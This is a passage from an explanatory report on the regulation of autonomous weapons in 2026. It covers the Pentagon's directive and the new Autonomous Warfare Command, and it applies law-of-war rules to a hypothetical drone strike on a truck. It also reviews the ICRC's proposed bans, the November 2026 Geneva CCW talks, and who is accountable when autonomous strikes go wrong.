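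The provision on planning is broader than the directive because it would apply even if the AI is not part of a weapon. It would cover the officer who accepts all 50 recommendations, although the bill does not specify how much judgment is enough. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who handled the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the new directive because he expects the military to want reliable weapons. But he said Congress could make a difference by protecting the human role in decisions to use force. The provisions may not survive in the final bill.

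### The command that wants more drones

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may soon send many more weapons through the directive's procedure. It is supposed to bring the armed services' scattered drone programs together under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027 and to have the command working at a basic level by October 1. Each service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

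According to The National Law Review, Trump can create the command himself, but the Senate has to confirm its leader, and the budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate committee's bill would authorize a similar command. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that the chances of getting that support into the final bill looked poor in December. The officials planning the command wrote that, if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

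Hegseth wants to use realistic exercises and, when possible, combat to decide which systems to expand, according to Marine Corps Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). This approach could work well for supply robots and remotely piloted drones, and Ukraine has improved its machines in much the same way. But using this approach for a drone that chooses its own targets conflicts with the directive, which requires tests and a second approval before operational use. Combat could add to those tests but could not replace them without a waiver.

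The Senate bill would also give the command authority over operational testing. Engineers would hear about faults from troops sooner, but a command whose job is to field drones quickly would help judge whether they are ready. Under the current directive, the Pentagon's independent testing office would still approve test plans for major programs.

Some teams already appear to struggle to follow the department's AI guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office survey of officials on ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. Four said that their projects' requirements did not match the department's "responsible AI" principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample,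 and some were at an early stage. But a faster schedule will not make the principles easier to follow, and the office that helps to teach them had filled only three of its ten posts.

### What should count as the weapon

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a much broader definition. It argues that the important decisions are moving from drones into the software that commands them, which combines sensor reports, assigns targets and decides when to strike. It would therefore apply the term "autonomous weapon system" to any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs in a munition or directs a whole force.

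Suppose a scout reports a truck, network software assigns the truck to a strike drone, and the drone destroys it. The drone's maker might call the drone semi-autonomous because it attacks only the targets it receives, even though no person chose the truck. CSIS would subject the network software to review, which makes sense because an error in choosing the target would arise there.

The existing definitions partly cover this case. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only what an operator has selected, and the directive defines an operator as a person. A drone that takes its targets from software is therefore outside the semi-autonomous category. This supports the view of Just Security's author that the definitions need an update rather than an overhaul. He wants the Pentagon to specify how narrowly a "specific target group" must be defined and to explain how to classify AI agents that plan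 and carry out several steps. He also accepts CSIS's basic point that autonomy may increasingly belong to a network of machines instead of a single weapon.

Neither proposal fully deals with the helmet. CSIS's formal definition leaves it out because a person still approves the strike. But CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any military AI agent whose actions "can lead to a kill". That would include the helmet, but it could also include software that decides which battery gets the next delivery of rockets. If all such software needed two approvals from senior officials, those officials would soon have hundreds of systems to review and little time for the most dangerous ones.

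CSIS wants the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now, in its own exercises, because Russia is learning from real combat. That is a fair argument for exercises, where mistakes do less harm and testers can record them. The evidence about Russia is less clear, because CSIS writes both that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone.

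A smaller change would apply the directive's rules on testing and clear controls to any software that recommends targets, without requiring the two senior reviews. The Army would then have to test a helmet's recommendations with tired soldiers, decoys and civilians present, and measure how many of the helmet's mistakes people catch. The Army would also have to show an officer whether a label came from what a soldier saw or from a drone's software.

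## The Geneva talks of November 2026 and the law of war

Directive 3000.09 binds only American forces, and the Pentagon can rewrite it, but the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to every army, whatever weapons it uses. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, met in Geneva to decide whether autonomous weapons need extra rules. They agreed to develop a text within two years but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

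### A truck on a valley road

Suppose a commander releases a strike drone to search a valley for trucks carrying rockets to the front. Jamming then cuts the radio link, so nobody can send the drone instructions when its software detects a flatbed truck with long shapes under a tarpaulin and several people sitting on top.

Most of the rules for this attack are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but accepts its basic rules on attacks.

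Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at enemy fighters and military objects, and must treat a person as a civilian if in doubt. A tank is a military object by nature, but an ordinary truck becomes one only through its use. It is a lawful target while it carries rockets, but not once it goes back to carrying potatoes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the Geneva Conventions, gives a similar example in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), in which an army uses a civilian bus to move soldiers and the bus returns to civilian service before the strike. Software that recognizes shapes cannot detect this change because the bus looks the same throughout.

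Suppose the truck does carry rockets, and the people on top are villagers who asked for a lift. Under the rule of proportionality, the commander may still attack unless the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The law has no formula for this comparison. Killing six villagers might be lawful if the rockets are about to hit a full barracks, and unlawful if the truck is taking damaged ones away for scrap. Software could count the villagers, but it could not assess how much the rockets matter that afternoon. Spoljaric (2024), in *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric*, asked how users can judge whether civilian harm will be excessive if they don't know exactly what, where or when the weapon will strike.

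Attackers must also take precautions. They must do everything feasible to check the target, choose a method and time that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. With a working link, an operator could send a scout for a closer look or wait until the villagers climb down. A drone without a link can take only the precautions programmed into it, such as aborting the attack if it detects people on an open truck.

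The driver might then stop, get out and raise his hands. The law would still allow an attack on the rockets, but not on him or on a soldier too badly wounded to fight. An operator could wait for the driver to walk clear, but software might not recognize the surrender. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons used against people could break the ban on "no quarter", which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

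The fifth rule applies long before anyone sees the truck. Article 36 of the protocol requires states to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, as Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, reminded diplomats in March. Reviewers might approve the drone for an empty desert and reject it for a valley full of farm trucks. It is less clear what they should do when engineers retrain its software. In September, the American and French delegates both listed the review of modified weapons as unfinished work, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

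### Judging strikes in advance

A pilot who steers a drone has to judge one truck. A commander who lets a drone choose has to judge every truck it might choose. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that commanders must make sure in advance that any possible strike would be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. The longer the search, the harder this gets:

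trucks to judge = trucks there at launch + trucks arriving per minute × minutes of searching

If the valley holds six trucks and another arrives every five minutes, the drone could encounter eight trucks in a ten-minute search and 30 in a two-hour search. If one truck in ten carries civilians, the chance that no truck it encounters is carrying civilians is 43% for the short search and 4% for the long one. The commander can allow for some of this risk by programming limits into the drone, but only for situations someone has anticipated.

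### Two bans and a set of limits

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. Laurent Gisel, who heads its weapons unit, stressed in August that the ICRC was not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

One ban would cover weapons that target people. The ICRC's proposed wording, weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", closely follows the definition in the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines. The similarity is deliberate, because the ICRC regards a mine as a crude autonomous weapon. The ban would not cover a drone that picked out tanks, even though tanks have crews.

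The other ban would cover unpredictable weapons, whose effects their users cannot adequately foresee. The ICRC is especially worried about software that keeps learning after a person activates the weapon, but its wider test is whether people can "sufficiently" understand, predict or explain what a weapon does. Nobody can fully explain why a neural network labeled one truck a rocket carrier, though tests can measure how often it is right in a particular kind of terrain. A strict reading of "sufficiently" would ban nearly all weapons that select targets with learned recognition software, while a loose one might ban only those that keep learning after activation.

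All other autonomous weapons would face limits on how long, over what area and on what scale they operate. People would have to supervise them and be able to step in and deactivate them. Armies could use them only where no civilians are present, and only against objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. The drone in the valley could therefore hunt for tanks but not for trucks carrying rockets, even on a road that civilians never use. This is stricter than existing law, which would allow a strike on such a truck.

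According to the ICRC, armies already keep most of their autonomous weapons within limits of this kind. For example, a warship's automatic defenses fire at incoming missiles on the open sea while sailors supervise. The limits would mainly prevent armies from moving on to weapons that roam over land looking for vehicles. They would not remove every risk. HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* reports that Gisel told AFP a loitering munition might dive onto a radar mounted on infrastructure that civilians also use. Although a radar is a military object by nature, the commander would still have to consider what surrounds it.

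The ban on weapons that target people would also be mostly preventive. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* reported in August 2026 that experts knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. ICRC (2026) cites the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which banned them before their use became widespread. That is a fair precedent for acting early, but armies had other ways to do what blinding lasers did, and would find it much harder to give up a drone that can find its own target after jamming cuts the link to its operator.

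### The case for relying on existing law

Opponents of a treaty argue that the law of war already covers autonomous weapons, a point the ICRC accepts. That law bans any weapon that users cannot aim at a specific military target. Russia's delegate said in September that he saw no convincing arguments for additional preventive restrictions. He agreed that people should control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how.

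The United States has been more willing to discuss details but has resisted new duties. In 2025 it objected to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which it called a new term and not a requirement of the law of war, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia complained that the phrase was subjective, which is true, but the Pentagon directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" is subjective too. By September 2026 the experts had agreed on other wording about control and human judgment, which the American delegate praised.

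There is also a humanitarian argument for these weapons, which Russia's delegate said could significantly reduce the harm of war. In the valley, the alternative to the drone might be a rocket salvo at the truck's last reported position. A drone with a small warhead can aim at the truck itself and abort the attack if it detects passengers, without being affected by fear or fatigue.

The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, rejects this, saying in Deutschlandfunk's *Rotes Kreuz* (2026) that wars fought with the latest technology have led to indiscriminate destruction. This is good evidence against the idea that accurate weapons protect civilians by themselves. It is weaker evidence about weapons that choose their own targets, because people selected many of the targets in those wars, and an accurate strike on a badly chosen target can still kill civilians.

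A bigger weakness in the humanitarian argument is that most of the drone's advantage in the valley comes from aiming well and being able to wait, which a remotely piloted drone can also do. Letting the software choose the truck helps civilians only if it recognizes them better than an operator would. That could be true in some places, but the makers of the systems in the earlier cases have not published the error rates needed to check.

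### Five days in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than a decade. The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 30 days on the subject between 2024 and 2026, and on September 4 it adopted "elements of an instrument" by consensus. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December of that year, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

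Reaching agreement required major concessions. Austria's delegate regretted that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. According to RBC-Ukraine, the American and Russian delegations removed a requirement that a person check AI-designated military targets before a strike. The ICRC had already complained in August that the draft no longer limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military objects by nature and did not ban targeting people.

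Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the review conference launch negotiations to produce a treaty within a year. According to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*, 163 states had voted at the UN in October for negotiations on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea had voted against. Nine abstained, including China. That vote could not settle the matter in Geneva, because the CCW decides by consensus and any of its 128 parties can block an agreement.

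The conference opened on November 16, and Russia immediately objected to letting observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. This delayed the agenda and pushed much of the week's discussion behind closed doors. Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. RBC-Ukraine, citing The Guardian, reports that diplomats said Russia deliberately stalled while the United States looked for a statement everyone could accept. The United States suggested allowing five years for the negotiations, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

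The positions of France and China are hard to determine. RBC-Ukraine lists France among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. But France's delegate had said in September that the next mandate could be for negotiations, and HeadTopics reports that France promoted a mixture of binding and non-binding rules during the conference. RBC-Ukraine also lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to, a month after China's abstention.

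The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday, November 21. The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate". Other reports translate the word as "elaborate". The expert group has two years to write an instrument and recommend its legal force. Thöni said in Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı* that states will decide at the end whether the text is binding, non-binding or a mixture.

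Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quotes a campaigner who thinks states have only postponed the decision for another two years. The mandate commits states to producing a text, as the previous one partly did, but Russia and the United States can each still block a binding text in 2028.

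Supporters have other options. Panama raised Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of parties can call a conference on a new protocol. A majority is 65, and Stop Killer Robots counted 66 parties in August that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. But such a conference might need consensus to adopt anything. States could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. The United States and Russia joined neither of those treaties and could stay out of this one too. Spoljaric argued in 2024 that humanitarian treaties influence governments and arms makers even when some states don't ratify them.

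### Which machines a treaty would reach

On the last night, diplomats considered a draft for a "framework protocol" that would mainly write down how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, according to HeadTopics' *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*. The table compares such a treaty with the ICRC's proposal.

| Machine | Treaty restating existing law | ICRC proposal |
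|---|---|---|
| Cargo helicopter or supply robot | Outside | Outside |
| Scouting drone | Outside | Outside |
| Helmet that recommends strikes | Outside | Outside |
| Strike drone that follows a vehicle an operator chose | Outside | Outside |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Covered, with no new limits | Allowed against missiles, under supervision |
| Strike drone that picks out tanks | Covered, with no new limits | Allowed for a limited time and area, away from civilians |
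| Strike drone that picks out ordinary trucks | Covered, with no new limits | Not allowed |
| Armed robot that picks out soldiers | Covered, with no new limits | Banned |

Most of the machines that armies are testing carry, scout or advise, so neither treaty would cover them. Ukraine's armed ground robots would also not be covered as long as people choose their targets. The Long-Range Precision Munition might be covered, depending on whether it can select a vehicle by itself. Patriot clearly would be covered, but its crews in 2003 were already supervising a defense against missiles, so the ICRC's limits would have helped only if "effective" supervision had meant better training and more time.

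The ICRC's position paper does not cover computer tools that help people decide, including the helmet, but existing law still applies to the people who use it. An officer who accepts a recommended strike has to do everything feasible to check the target, and rereading the label is not enough if a scout could take another look. The requirement that RBC-Ukraine says the Americans and Russians removed would have made this duty more explicit.

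### Who answers for the truck

Suppose a drone mistook irrigation pipes under a tarpaulin for rockets and killed a family on the way to market. Software on a helmet network had recommended the search, an officer had accepted the recommendation, and the commander had allowed two hours for the search. The developer's tests had shown that the drone sometimes made this mistake, and an operator was watching until the link failed.

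The state is the easiest party to hold responsible. It is legally responsible for what its armed forces do and owes compensation for unlawful attacks, even if no one meant to break the law, but the family's relatives may have no court where they can claim it.

Criminal law can punish the people involved but not the software, and each person's guilt depends on what they knew and intended. The commander could be guilty of a war crime if he knew that market traffic filled the road and released the drone anyway. The operator could also be guilty if he saw children on the video and chose not to stop the attack while he still could. An officer who reasonably believed the recommendation has probably made a mistake, which is not normally a crime. A developer who hid the test results might face charges, but one who reported them to the army probably would not, even if the army then failed to pass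 them on.

Some lawyers see a gap here, because each person contributed something and perhaps none knew enough to be guilty. The usual rule for commanders does not help much. It makes them liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, but a drone is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons could erode accountability. The UN human rights office has raised similar concerns, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

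Other lawyers answer that releasing the drone was itself the attack, so the person who decided to release it had to judge what it might hit. The ICRC agrees about this duty and writes that people remain accountable for these judgments and can't hand them to a machine, but it doesn't discuss in its paper how to hold them to account. An artillery officer who shells a house by honest mistake may also never face trial, so the lack of a conviction after a drone strike doesn't necessarily mean that autonomy created a gap in accountability.

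This second view is more convincing about who has the duty. But proving that somebody failed in that duty gets harder as more people and programs take part. The commander can point to the recommendation, the officer to the tests, and the developer to the two-hour search that the tests never covered. The Patriot shootings involved fewer people and much simpler software, yet Central Command decided that the F/A-18 case warranted no disciplinary action.

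Better records would make it easier to prove who was at fault. According to the ICRC, the July 2026 draft of the experts' text would have required autonomous weapons to be traceable and explainable. But its definition of such weapons would not have covered the helmet's recommendations. France's delegate said in September that the experts still had to determine how accountability would work in practice.
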